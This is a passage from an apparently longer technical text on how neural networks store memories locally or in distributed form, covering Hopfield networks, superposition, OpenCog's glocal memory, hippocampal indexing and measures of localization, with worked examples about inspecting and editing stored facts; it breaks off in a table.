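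A network can instead have a unit for each combination, such as "Eiffel Tower in Paris", but like a local code, this requires another unit for each new combination. It can also give each role in a fact its own group of units, like the agent and object modules in the chimpanzee example. The network can then represent only one such fact at a time, unless it has several copies of the modules. A third option is to combine each item with its role into a new pattern and add those patterns together. An inspector who knew only the pattern for Paris might then fail to recognize Paris in the fact, because the pattern for "Paris as the location" need not contain the pattern for Paris.

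Memories stored in a distributed network are also hard to tell apart from false ones. Hinton and colleagues define a genuine memory as a pattern that is stable because the weights changed when it occurred, and a *confabulation* as one that is stable because of how the weights store other patterns. Both are stable states, and they can look alike. In Hopfield's simulations with 30 units and five patterns, about 10% of random starting points led to stable states with no obvious meaning. Sompolinsky describes other stable states that mix several memories.

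Hinton and colleagues trained a small network to turn 20 three-letter words into arbitrary patterns of meaning. After long training, it was right 99.9% of the time. When they removed one of its 20 middle units, it typically made slightly more errors on several words instead of losing one word completely. In 10,000 tests with a unit removed, it made 140 errors, and in 83 of those it produced exactly the meaning of a different word. A user could not tell from such an output that it was wrong, because connections among the meaning units had turned a damaged pattern into a valid one.

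They also damaged the network by adding random noise to its connections, which reduced its accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%. Retraining restored it much faster than the network had first learned. When they left a few words out of the retraining, performance on those words also improved substantially, even though all the pairings were random. The same weights stored every word, so removing noise for some words removed it for the others. This helps repair accidental damage, but it is a problem for an engineer who disrupts weights to delete something, because later training on other material could bring the deleted information back.

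### How new facts can overwrite old ones

Training a distributed network on new items alone can also make it lose old knowledge, even when it has room for both. Researchers call this *catastrophic interference* or *catastrophic forgetting*.

A network with four inputs and one output is enough to show the effect. One input is on for every landmark, and each of the other three is on for a single building. An output of 1 means Paris and −1 means Rome. The weights start at zero. For each building, training changes the two active weights equally until the output is correct, and then moves on:

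| Latest training | Shared weight | Eiffel Tower weight | Colosseum weight | Pantheon weight | Output for the Eiffel Tower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower in Paris | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Colosseum in Rome | −0.25 | 0.5 | −0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Pantheon in Rome | −0.625 | 0.5 | −0.75 | −0.375 | −0.125 |

After two lessons about buildings in Rome, the network places the Eiffel Tower in Rome too, although no one trained it to do so. The tower's own weight hasn't changed, but training on the later examples moved the shared weight, which changed the output. One set of weights does get all three buildings right: 0 for the shared input, 1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for each of the others. Training on the three buildings in rotation would lead to a correct solution, but the engineer would need to have kept the old examples.

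Hinton and colleagues expected small changes to many weights to protect old memories, because for unrelated patterns some changes help, others hinder, and they mostly cancel. In the table, the changes don't cancel, because both Roman buildings push the shared weight in the same direction. Hopfield's original rule avoids this problem by adding the same products whatever the network already contains, so the order of the patterns makes no difference. The total number of patterns is what limits the rule.

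### More features than dimensions

The sharing described so far is mostly of weights. Activations can also be shared, if a network has more properties of the input to represent than it has neurons. Many researchers think that networks represent each feature as a direction in activation space, so that an activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present. A space with 1,000 dimensions can hold at most 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but a network can represent more features than that by using directions that overlap slightly. This is called *superposition*.

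In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to show how this can arise. Each network compresses a list of feature values, *x*, into a shorter vector, *h = W·x*, and is trained to reconstruct *x* as *x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ·h + b)*. The columns of *W* are the directions of the features, *b* contains an adjustable constant for each feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

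Consider three features in two dimensions. The most even arrangement has three arrows of length 1, separated by 120 degrees, like the corners of a triangle. To read a feature, the network measures how far *h* extends along that feature's arrow. For feature 1, this gives

*x₁ + (W₁·W₂)·x₂ + (W₁·W₃)·x₃*

The last two terms are the *interference*. With arrows at 120 degrees, both products are −0.5, so any other active feature lowers the reading for feature 1 by half its own value. If *b* is zero, some typical inputs give these results:

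| Feature values | Readings before ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (0.9, 0.4, 0) | (0.7, −0.05, −0.65) | (0.7, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

With one feature active, the network reconstructs the input perfectly, because ReLU removes the negative interference. With two, it underestimates both and can lose the weaker one altogether. With all three, the arrows cancel and the network outputs zero.

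Superposition is therefore worthwhile only if features are *sparse*, meaning that each is usually absent. Suppose each feature is independently present (1) with probability *p* and absent (0) otherwise. If the network gives two features a dimension each and always outputs the average value for the third, the expected squared error is *p·(1 − p)*. With the triangle, it is *1.5p² + 1.5p³*. The two errors are equal at *p* = 1/3. At *p* = 0.01, the triangle's error is about 65 times smaller, but at *p* = 0.5 it is more than twice as large.

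Elhage and colleagues found the same dependence in trained networks. They gave a network two dimensions in which to represent five features of different importance. When the features were often active, the network represented only the two most important ones. As the features became sparser, it represented more of them. A network without ReLU never represented more than two, because a purely linear network loses more through interference than it gains by representing an extra feature.

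They measured each feature's share of the space with the formula

*D_i = |W_i|² / (the sum over all j of (Ŵ_i·W_j)²)*

where *Ŵ_i* is the feature's direction scaled to length 1. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1. Each corner of the triangle scores 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds, and the three scores add up to the two available dimensions. In larger networks, features clustered at particular scores that corresponded to triangles, pentagons, tetrahedra and especially opposite pairs, in which two features share one dimension. Elhage and colleagues suspected that some of this geometry was peculiar to their toy networks, and they considered it very unclear which results would carry over to real ones.

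Superposition explains why a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. It also complicates the case that Hinton and colleagues made for distributed codes. Olah argues in a 2023 note that these codes have two separate advantages, which compete for the same space. Thorpe's binary code uses four neurons to represent 16 items one at a time, but the same neurons could instead represent four features in any combination. Combining features lets a network generalize from familiar features to new objects, while superposition lets it represent more items. A network can have some of both advantages if only a few of its features are active at once.

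### What later work has confirmed and revised

The toy networks left open whether large models work this way. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) analyzed four families of openly available language models and found strong superposition, meaning that the models represent all their features in overlapping directions. When many directions share a space of *m* dimensions, their squared overlaps are about 1/*m*, so two directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03. Their toy model therefore predicts that a language model's prediction error falls in inverse proportion to its width, and the four families matched this prediction. The match supports the theory but doesn't identify any particular feature.

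A narrow network may leave some features out completely. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reports that features in small toy models split into two groups, one with clear directions and one with almost none, even when all the features are equally common and important. As the models got wider, more features gained directions, until every feature had one. An inspector can't assume that a narrow network represents a feature just because it represents similar ones.

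Even a feature that has a direction may be hard to read. A September 2026 review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, measures superposition by how many features someone can read back per dimension, so the result depends on the reading method as well as the network. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes *linear representation*, in which activations are a sum of feature directions, from *linear accessibility*, in which a linear readout can recover each feature. Linear representation doesn't guarantee linear accessibility. In the triangle, an inspector who skipped the ReLU step would record −0.5 for absent features.

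Interference between features can also be useful rather than just noise, as Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They trained networks to compress lists of the words that occur together in internet text. Words in real text are correlated, and the networks arranged their features so that correlated ones reinforced one another. The ReLU step still helped to prevent false positives. Elhage and colleagues had seen a hint of useful interference in 2022, when their networks placed correlated features close together if there was no room to keep them at right angles. Prieto and colleagues argue that the effect makes the standard account incomplete for realistic data.

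*Spectral Superposition* (2026) separates incidental interference from structural interference, which occurs because concepts are related. In its example, features for a hand game interfere with one another, and so do features for a coin, but the two sets don't interfere with each other. These overlaps carry information about the concepts, which methods lose if they treat every feature as independent. Much current work does this, including sparse autoencoders, which split activations into a long list of separate directions. The paper also notes that changing one feature disturbs the others that share its directions.

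Superposition in activations also makes weights harder to interpret. If two layers both represent features in superposition, the weights between those features include side effects of the overlaps. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these *interference weights* in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. Suppose the triangle's features stand for the Eiffel Tower, the Colosseum and the Louvre. An inspector who calculated the effective weight from the tower to the Colosseum would get −0.5, even though the network only had to copy each feature, which requires no link between the two landmarks. Olah and colleagues think such weights may be the main obstacle to understanding a whole model from its weights, but they describe their results as very preliminary.

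Discarding small weights doesn't solve the problem, because in realistic cases useful weights and interference weights can be the same size. Another approach is to train the network twice from different random starting points and compare the weights. In one toy model, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, the useful weights were positive in both runs, while the interference weights were unrelated between runs. But that result may depend on the data. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared how ten toy networks arranged the same features. With uncorrelated inputs, the angles between features had an average correlation of only 0.17 or 0.18 from one network to another. Under what the paper calls global correlation, the figure was between 0.80 and 0.92. If real text has a similar effect, much of the interference will recur in every training run,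 and comparing runs won't expose it.

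## Linked local and distributed records

An engineer can delete a memory from a Hopfield network by subtracting its contribution to the weights, but needs a copy of the memory to do so. A local record kept beside the distributed one could supply that copy. Goertzel and several coauthors argued for pairing the two kinds of record in *Glocal memory: a critical design principle for artificial brains and minds* (2010), though their reasons concerned intelligence rather than inspection. Goertzel writes in an essay on the IEET website that local representations suit symbolic thinking because they are easier to manipulate and combine, while distributed ones suit analogy and creative thinking because they are easy to reshape and to find from part of their content.

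In their 2014 chapter, Goertzel and colleagues call the two records of an item its *key* and its *map*. The key is a local record that holds some significant aspects of the item in a simple form. The map includes the key and represents the item as a combination of fragments of other items. This combination can shift over time. For the Eiffel Tower, the key might be a single node, and the map might combine that node with fragments of memories about Paris, iron bridges and waiting in line. Activating the key usually activates the map, and changing the item generally takes coordinated changes to both.

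### A key for one memory

The eight-unit Hopfield network stores A = (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1) and B = (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1). Adding just one unit gives it a key for A. The new unit, which is either on or off, adds up the values of the other eight, reversing the sign of the last four, and turns on if the total is at least 6. While it is on, it pushes each of the eight units toward that unit's value in A with a strength of 8.

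The key's total depends on how closely the network's state matches A:

| State of the network | Total at the key | Key |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | On |
| A with one unit wrong | 6 | On |
| A with two units wrong | 4 | Off |
| B | 0 | Off |
| The reverse of A | −8 | Off |

Even a slightly damaged copy of the map therefore evokes the key. Recall also works in the other direction. When the network is in state B, the existing weights hold each unit in place with a strength of 6. Turning on the key applies a push of 8, so the four units that differ between A and B flip one after another, and the network arrives at A. A push of 5 would flip no units, and the key would be one of the exceptions that the definition allows.

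The key unit responds only to A, whereas the 28 original weights can't distinguish A from its reverse. The key's connections also record A's value at each unit, so an engineer can read the pattern from them and delete it by subtracting its products from the weights. B has no key, so deleting B still requires a copy from somewhere else.

### Attention as a currency

OpenCog, which Goertzel's group built on a graph of typed nodes and links, forms its maps differently. *Economic Attention Networks* (Ikle, Pitt and colleagues, 2009) describes a mechanism that allocates computing resources among items and also serves as a distributed memory. Each node or link, called an *Atom*, has two numbers attached to it. *Short-term importance* reflects how urgently the system needs the Atom now, and *long-term importance* reflects the value of keeping it in memory. A separate process can delete Atoms with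 low long-term importance.

Both numbers work like currencies with a normally fixed supply, so one Atom can gain importance only if other Atoms or a central bank lose the same amount. Activity in a Hopfield network has no fixed total. The Atoms with the most short-term importance make up the *attentional focus*. A *Hebbian link* from one Atom to another stores an estimate of the probability that the second is in the focus when the first is. An inverse link stores an estimate of the probability that the second is not in the focus when the first is.

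The network updates these values in cycles. In each cycle, it first gives *wages* to Atoms that some other process, such as logical inference, has found useful. When researchers test the network as a memory, the cue takes the place of that process. If the cue covers 10 of 100 Atoms, the formula gives each of those 10 Atoms nine times as much as each of the other 90.

Atoms also pay *rent* on the short-term importance they hold:

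*rent = R · max(0, log(20·s / s_max) / 2)*

Here *s* is the Atom's importance, *s_max* is the recent maximum and *R* sets the general level of rent. An Atom with half the maximum importance pays about 77% of the top rent, one with a tenth pays about 23%, and one with a twentieth or less pays nothing. Important Atoms keep paying rent, so one that earns no wages tends to drop out of the focus.

The next step strengthens links between Atoms that are important at the same time. If *x* is the product of their importances, each measured as a fraction of the maximum, the new strength is

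*c′ = d·x + (1 − x)·c*

where *c* is the old strength and *d* is a setting. Suppose two Atoms are at 80% and 50% of the maximum, the link between them is 0.1, and *d* is 0.5. Then *x* is 0.4, and the link rises to 0.26. Atoms that often become important together end up strongly linked, and a set of them is what OpenCog uses as a map.

Finally, Atoms *diffuse* part of their short-term importance along their links. In one version only Atoms in the focus do this, and in another the chance of diffusing rises with importance. An Atom can pass on only up to a set share of its importance in one round. Suppose the limit is 60%, and the Eiffel Tower's node has links of 0.6 to "Paris", 0.6 to "waiting in line" and 0.3 to "iron". These add up to 1.5, so the network scales them down to 24%, 24% and 12%. Leaving out wages and rent, a tower node that starts with 100 units keeps 40 and passes on 24, 24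 and 12. If an Atom needs 10 units to enter the focus, all three linked Atoms now qualify, so the key has brought the rest of its map into the focus.

Recall from the map uses the same links. Suppose "Paris" and "waiting in line" start with 50 units of importance each, have a link of 0.6 to each other, and have the same links as before to the tower and to "iron". After one round of diffusion, those two have 32 units each, the tower has 24 and "iron" has 12, so the tower enters the focus although nobody mentioned it. "Iron" alone might not bring the tower into the focus. If it starts with 100 units and has 30 equally strong links to different things, it passes only 2% of its importance along each, so the tower receives 2 units.

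A map can exist before it has a key. OpenCog's design includes an explicit process called *map formation*, which looks for prominent sets of Atoms that become important together and creates a new node for each set to serve as its key. Logical inference can then handle the whole set as one item. *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) calls this process "map encapsulation" and adds that the opposite conversion, from a local record to a distributed one, happens implicitly as inference and attention operate on a node.

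These maps are much easier to read than patterns in a neural network because their parts are Atoms, many of which have names. An inspector can activate the tower's node and list what comes into the focus with it, but the list doesn't show how the items are related. "Eiffel Tower, Paris, iron" would fit both an iron tower in Paris and a tower made of Paris iron, so the inspector also needs the typed links, which specify the relations.

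### What OpenCog has tested

Ikle and colleagues stored patterns in an economic attention network and tried to retrieve them from noisy cues. They tested the network with a standard rule for strengthening links and with a rule by Amos Storkey that increases the capacity of Hopfield networks. They report the results only in words. The network could generally store about as many memories as a Hopfield network with the same number of nodes and links, as long as each memory fit in the attentional focus. If the focus was too small, the Atoms in a memory couldn't all stay active.

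That condition matters less for OpenCog, because they expected its memories to be small. A memory in a classical Hopfield experiment activates about 20% to 50% of the units, and they expected OpenCog's to be 10 to 100 times smaller. In a network of 10,000 Atoms, that means about 20 to 500 Atoms instead of 2,000 to 5,000. But the comparison with Hopfield networks is about capacity, and a memory with fewer active parts also contains less information.

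Their closest test of the glocal idea was map formation, which in effect adds keys to a distributed memory. They say that in preliminary results it raised capacity beyond what the attention network could achieve alone. They give no figures for this increase either, and they left a full discussion of the experiments for a later publication.

The paper also proves that, for suitable settings, repeated updates make an Atom's importance converge to a stable value. To work as a memory, the network must also settle on the right pattern. For a second version of the equations, Ikle and colleagues sketch an argument that a stored set of Atoms would stay in the focus once there, and they promise a rigorous proof elsewhere.

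Work on OpenCog after 2009 focused more on keys than maps. In *A Novel Strategy for Hybridizing Subsymbolic and Symbolic Learning and Representation*, Goertzel (2011) proposed linking OpenCog's nodes to stable patterns in DeSTIN, a neural network for vision. Linking to DeSTIN would have been a harder test because its patterns have no names. He thought passing one system's output to the other would not be enough, so he planned an intermediate layer for patterns such as "two eyes side by side", without fixing the distance between them. Most of the plan had not been implemented when he published it. Six years later, *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* reported that most work with OpenCog had concentrated on the local representation.

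Later papers describe the attention mechanism mainly as a way to manage resources. *Patterns of Cognition* (2021) calls it a crude but computationally light approximation of the best allocation of attention, which would take far too much computation to find. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) refers to practical experiments on keeping the focus from getting stuck on a few Atoms or scattering over too many. Those experiments help to show that importance can spread in a controlled way, but they don't measure how often a key retrieves the right map or a map retrieves the right key.

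Other groups have combined the two kinds of record. Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller describe Joshua Blue, which Sam Adams and colleagues developed at IBM. Many of its nodes had specific meanings, and its designers intended activity to spread among the nodes and form larger assemblies. In practice, it controlled a simple agent in a simulated world, and it was no longer in active development by 2012. All of this provides very little evidence that linked records improve an AI system.

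### What brains suggest

Goertzel and his coauthors also argued from biology. Some neurons in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain's temporal lobe, respond to a particular person, such as Jennifer Aniston, whether the cue is her face, voice or name. Neuroscientists call them *concept cells*. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, appears to store memories as diffuse patterns over many neurons. In *How might the brain represent complex symbolic knowledge?*, Goertzel (2014) hypothesizes that concept cells and cortical patterns are two linked records of the same concept. He says that working out the details would take data that did not yet exist.

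A concept cell is weaker evidence for a local record than it seems. Suppose researchers record from 100 neurons in a region with 10 million and find one that responds to Aniston. If only one neuron in the region responded to her, the chance of recording from it would have been 1 in 100,000, so the finding suggests that many others do too. Gastaldi and Gerstner (2024) therefore treat a memory as an assembly of concept cells, and define the overlap between two memories as the fraction of cells their assemblies share. A small assembly with little overlap could still serve as a key, but it wouldn't be a single unit that an engineer could remove without affecting anything else.

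*Hippocampal indexing theory*, which Timothy Teyler and Pascal DiScenna proposed in 1986, explains what such a key might do. An experience activates a pattern of cells across the cortex, and the hippocampus stores a record of which cells were active together. When part of the pattern occurs again, it activates that record, which reactivates the rest. The hippocampus thus indexes contents stored in the cortex. This process involves both directions of recall in a glocal memory, since a fragment of the map evokes the key and the key evokes the rest of the map.

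In their 1995 theory of *complementary learning systems*, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly gave a different reason for having two records. A network that learns quickly in shared weights can overwrite what it already knows, as the four-input network did when it moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome. Learning slowly avoids this, but then the network can't retain something that happened once. In their theory, the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly, in patterns that overlap little, and later replays them to the cortex. Each replay adjusts the cortex slightly, and these adjustments are mixed with others for older knowledge. Training the four-input network on its three buildings in rotation mixes old and new lessons in the same way.

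The theory also predicts that the two records can become separated. People with damage to the hippocampus often lose recent memories but keep much older ones, which fits the idea that the cortex can eventually recall a memory without help. If so, an old memory may be a map that no longer needs its key, which gives reason to doubt that links between local and distributed records last on their own.

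### Addresses without contents

More recent work has given the index a mathematical form. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, describe memories that store two patterns for each item, a *key* for finding it and a *value* with its content. They suggest that the brain stores keys in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, and values in the cortex. The simplest version multiplies every element of an item's key by every element of its value and adds the products to a shared table of weights. Given a query *q*, a memory with two items returns

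*(q·k₁)·v₁ + (q·k₂)·v₂*

where *q·k₁* measures how closely the query matches the first key. If each key has length 1 and the two are at right angles, then querying with the first key returns exactly *v₁*. If their overlap is 0.6, the same query returns *v₁* plus 60% of *v₂*. Keys therefore need to differ from one another even when the contents are alike, and storing them separately from the values makes that possible. A Hopfield network has no such freedom, because each pattern serves as both its own key and its own value.

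A *separation* step can reduce the mixing. One common method is to raise the number *e* to the power of each match and divide by the total. If the memory first multiplies the matches of 1 and 0.6 by 10, the first item gets about 98% of the weight and the second about 2%. Most current language models use the same operation to find relevant earlier words in a text. But if the separation is perfect, a little noise in the query could make the memory select the wrong item completely.

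Keys in this sense, unlike Goertzel's, need not describe the item, just as a page number in an index doesn't describe the subject. Chandra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) take this furthest, with a model of the hippocampus in which a fixed set of stable states, a *scaffold*, exists before any memory does. A new memory attaches its content to one of those states. This avoids the abrupt failure of an overloaded Hopfield network, but an inspector who looked only at the scaffold couldn't tell what the network had stored. Retrieval also runs from key to value by default. Going from the content back to its address requires either return connections or running the table of weights in reverse, which works well only if the values differ enough from one another.

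Gershman and colleagues think that forgetting usually results from failed retrieval, and that the information may still be there. They support this partly with a mathematical result about simple network layers. Training such a layer by repeated small corrections gives it final weights equal to its initial weights plus one term for each training input, so in that sense the layer never forgets. But the final weights contain only the sum of these terms. Where the contributions of two patterns cancel, as those of A and B often do, nobody could recover either one from the resulting zero. The result gives engineers a reason to test whether deleted information remains, but doesn't guarantee that they could extract it.

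A different model has no separate storage location for each memory. Bhandarkar and McClelland (2025), in *Neural Computation Without Slots*, define a *slot* as a set of storage elements reserved for one item. They start from a modern version of the Hopfield network, which gives each memory its own hidden neuron and stores the pattern in that neuron's connections. They argue that brains probably have no such exclusive storage, because studies of the hippocampus have found memories spread over small, overlapping groups of neurons.

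In their *K-winner* network, an input activates the *K* hidden neurons that match it best. Each hidden neuron connects to only some of the input units. Learning moves the winners' weights part of the way toward the new pattern:

*w ← w + ε·(x − w)*

If one neuron wins and *ε* is 1, the new memory completely replaces what that neuron stored. If *ε* is 0.2, a weight of 1 falls to 0.8 after one conflicting pattern and to about 0.33 after five. Spreading a memory over several neurons also means that only part of it is lost when a later memory uses one of them. In simulations with patterns presented one at a time, the K-winner network distinguished older memories better than the one-neuron version and was only slightly worse on the newest ones.

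This improvement makes the memory harder to inspect. In a one-neuron memory, each hidden neuron's connections hold one pattern, so an inspector can list the stored patterns by reading the connections. In the K-winner network, the key is itself a small distributed representation. One neuron's connections may therefore hold a blend of several memories, and disabling that neuron would weaken all of them.

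### Using the link to inspect a memory

A reliable key would give an inspector a starting point in a distributed memory. To find a fact about the Eiffel Tower, the inspector could activate the tower's key instead of trying cues until something relevant appeared. The inspector could then record the map the key evokes and see which elements an edit would affect. Starting again from parts of the map tests whether they lead back to the same key. This second test is needed because a key can evoke a plausible map that the system never uses when it answers questions without going through the key.

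Some maps will have no key. In the example with A and B, an inspector who read only the keys would find A and conclude that the network had stored only one memory. OpenCog's map formation creates nodes only for prominent patterns, so a set of Atoms that rarely becomes important together may not get one. To find such maps, an inspector has to start the network from many cues and look for stable patterns that activate no key. An exhaustive search is easy with eight units but impractical with 100, which have about 10^30 possible states. Some of the stable patterns without keys may also be confabulations.

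A key can also stay in place while its map drifts. Siegelmann (2008) describes an experiment in which people learned a face and then saw a series of faces ranging from that one to another. Their memory of the original partly merged with the new face, but only if the series was shown in gradual order. Each face was apparently close enough to the remembered one to count as the same person, and shifted the memory a little.

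The same thing can happen to A. Suppose later learning has replaced A's contribution to the weights with that of a similar pattern, (−1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1), but left the key unchanged. The new pattern gives the key a total of 4, so the key stays off when the network recalls that pattern. If an inspector turns the key on, its input of 8 to the two changed units exceeds the opposing input of 6 from the weights and brings back the old version of A. The inspector then reads a memory that the network no longer retrieves from ordinary cues. To catch this, the inspector would have to compare what the network recalls from the key with what it recalls from a partial pattern, and then run the network without the key to see whether it stays in the state the key produced.

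Editing one record but not the other causes a third kind of failure. If an engineer removes A's key, the 28 weights still restore A from a damaged copy. If the engineer subtracts A from the weights but leaves the key, turning the key on from state B still produces A, because the key's push of 8 exceeds B's hold of 7. A lasts only while the key is on, but if the network also stores the states it visits, as many learning systems do, it will write A back into its weights.

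OpenCog could restore a deleted key in a similar way. Deleting the tower's node leaves the Hebbian links among "Paris", "waiting in line" and "iron" intact. If those Atoms become important together often enough, map formation could create a new node for them. The new node might not have the old name, so a search for "Eiffel Tower" could miss it even though it works as a key.

Corrections raise the same problem as deletions. If an engineer changes the tower's explicit "located in" link to Rome, a direct query will return Rome. But the tower's node may still bring "Paris" into the focus, where the inference process is likely to use it next. Weakening the Hebbian link between the tower and "Paris" would reduce that risk, but importance could still travel from the tower through "waiting in line" to "Paris", along a link that also belongs to the map for the Louvre.

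## Measuring how local a representation is

An engineer who edits the Eiffel Tower's location needs to know how much of the system is involved in representing the tower. Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller propose a rough measure of this. When someone presents the tower to a system, certain elements tend to become active, some more reliably than others. These elements make up the tower's *internal image*. For a chosen set of things, the system's degree of localization is the percentage of its elements that belong strongly to the internal image of an average thing in the set.

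In a Hopfield network of 10,000 units where each memory activates half of them, that percentage is 50. In a knowledge base like Cyc, with 250,000 terms of which a typical item activates 25, it is 0.01. The percentage measures spread, so a higher number means a less local memory. This is the opposite of ordinary usage, which Goertzel and colleagues follow when they describe the Hopfield network as having a low degree of localization and Cyc as having a very high one.

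They intended only a rough categorization, and they conceded that it can be unclear what counts as an element. The choice of element matters even in the eight-unit Hopfield network that stores A and B. Each pattern has four units at 1 and four at −1, so if only a value of 1 counts as active, the spread among units is 50%. But storing either pattern changed all 28 weights, so the spread among weights is 100%.

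### Counting active neurons

The percentage also depends on the line between strong and weak activity. Take four neurons that fire 10, 5, 5 and 0 times a second when a monkey sees a face. The spread is 75% if any firing counts, but 25% if the threshold is 6. Neuroscientists often avoid a threshold by using *Treves–Rolls sparseness*, which is the square of the mean firing rate divided by the mean of the squared rates:

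*a = (Σr / n)² / (Σr² / n)*

Here *r* is the rate of one neuron, *n* is the number of neurons, and Σ sums over all neurons. If *k* neurons fire equally and the rest are silent, *a* is *k/n*, the same as the spread. For the four neurons above, *a* is 25/37.5, or about 0.67. Despite the name, a higher value means the activity is less sparse.

Rolls and Treves (2011) apply the measure both across neurons for one stimulus and across stimuli for one neuron, and the results can differ greatly. Suppose there are four neurons and four pictures. If all four neurons respond only to the Eiffel Tower, each neuron responds to a quarter of the pictures, but the tower activates every neuron. If one neuron responds to all the pictures and the others stay silent, each picture activates a quarter of the neurons, but the active neuron doesn't distinguish the tower from the other pictures. A quarter of the possible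 responses occur in both cases, so an inspector who looks only at the overall average can't tell the two codes apart.

Activations in an artificial network can be negative, unlike firing rates, and positive and negative values can cancel in the first sum. Pattern A adds up to zero, so its Treves–Rolls sparseness is 0 even though all eight units take part. The *participation ratio* avoids this by squaring the activations first:

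*PR = (Σx²)² / Σx⁴*

This ratio gives a number of elements instead of a share, and it equals *n* times the Treves–Rolls sparseness of the squared activations. If *k* elements are equally active, the ratio is *k*, so pattern A scores 8. But large activations dominate the ratio. If one neuron has an activation of 10 and a hundred others have activations of 1, the ratio is only about 4. A later neuron that summed all 101 values would get 100 from the small ones and 10 from the large one, so someone who inspected only the four most active neurons would miss most of the later neuron's input.

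A system built to be local can also score as highly distributed. In *Localist models are compatible with information measures*, Page (2017) simulated a network with one unit for each of 110 pictures of faces. Each unit received more input when the picture shown was more similar to its own, and the network recognized all 110. Its mean Treves–Rolls sparseness was 0.85. Page says that Rolls and Treves take values above about 0.6 as a sign of a "very distributed code". The score was high because a picture of one face also activated the units for similar faces.

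Page used the same network to question a 1996 study of 14 neurons in monkeys. Abbott, Rolls and Tovee had found that the number of faces they could tell apart from the neurons' responses grew exponentially with the number of neurons they recorded, and they concluded that the code was distributed. Page's local network showed the same growth, even when he excluded the unit for the displayed face. The other units' weaker responses still indicated which faces the displayed face resembled.

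Page says a unit represents a face locally if it responds more to that face than to any other and the difference matters to the task. A layer of such units might still count as distributed under Hinton and colleagues' definition, because each unit is active for many faces. Both descriptions fit the recordings, so an inspector also has to find out whether later stages use only the most active unit or the whole pattern of activity.

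### One code on two sets of axes

All these measures count activity along the neurons' axes, so rotating a vector can change its score without changing its information. The table shows a code with one neuron for each of four buildings, and the same code after a rotation:

| Building | Original activations | Activations after the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (½, ½, ½, ½) |
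| Colosseum | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (½, −½, ½, −½) |
| Louvre | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (½, ½, −½, −½) |
| Pantheon | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (½, −½, −½, ½) |

The rotation raises each building's participation ratio from 1 to 4, and every neuron now helps represent every building. An inspector can still detect the tower by adding the four activations and halving the total, which gives 1 for the tower and 0 for each other building.

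In the original code, switching off the first neuron erases the tower and leaves the other buildings intact. In the rotated code, it reduces the reading for each building from 1 to 0.75. But an engineer who knows the tower's direction can still erase the tower alone by subtracting the average of the four activations from each one. That turns the tower's vector into zeros and doesn't change the other three, whose activations already average zero. The tower can be removed without affecting the others because the four directions, unlike those in superposition, are at right angles.

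Some networks would behave identically with either version. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) gives the example of a network with two layers of weights and no activation function, which computes

*f(x) = W₂·W₁·x*

If an engineer rotates the first layer's output by a matrix *O* and builds the reverse rotation into the second layer, the network computes *W₂·O⁻¹·O·W₁·x*. The two rotations cancel, so the output is the same for every input. A neuron in the middle layer could therefore represent almost anything without affecting the network's behavior, and its participation ratio gives no information about how the network works.

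### Why the neuron axes can be special

Most networks apply an activation function such as ReLU to each neuron separately, and a later layer can't generally undo a rotation that comes before this step. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so it turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating that back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Because the choice of axes changes the result, researchers call the neuron axes a *privileged basis*.

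Counting active entries is hard to interpret when a layer has no privileged basis, meaning that a different choice of axes would serve equally well. Elhage and colleagues point out that this was true of the hidden layer in their basic toy model, because ReLU acted only on the model's output. They compare that layer to the *residual stream* of a transformer, the design behind most current language models. The residual stream is the running vector to which each layer adds its result. A transformer also has layers of neurons with activation functions, where counting active neurons makes more sense.

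A privileged basis makes it possible for features to line up with neurons, but *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) explains that they can still lie along combinations of neurons. One reason for them to line up is that ReLU moves a vector onto an axis when one neuron is positive and all the others are negative, as it does with (1, −1). *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposed that neurons that are often active alone should therefore be easier to interpret. In its data, neurons whose activity followed that of the rest of the population did tend to be less interpretable, but other differences between the neurons might explain this correlation.

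*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) provides more direct evidence from an experiment. When the usual activation functions were replaced with ones that favored different directions, the activations clustered around those directions rather than the neuron axes. This suggests that any tendency for individual neurons to have recognizable meanings comes partly from the choice of activation function, which engineers could change. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) considers functions that favor no axes. If a network used them throughout, an inspector would have no reason to start with individual neurons.

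### What a selective neuron shows

Suppose an inspector finds a neuron that responds strongly to the Eiffel Tower. The inspector still has to check whether it responds to anything else, whether other neurons respond to the tower, and whether removing it changes what the system does. Researchers often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to all of them, but four imaginary neurons show how they can come apart:

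| Neuron | Responds only to the tower? | Do others respond to the tower? | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only detector of the tower | Yes | No | Answers about the tower fail |
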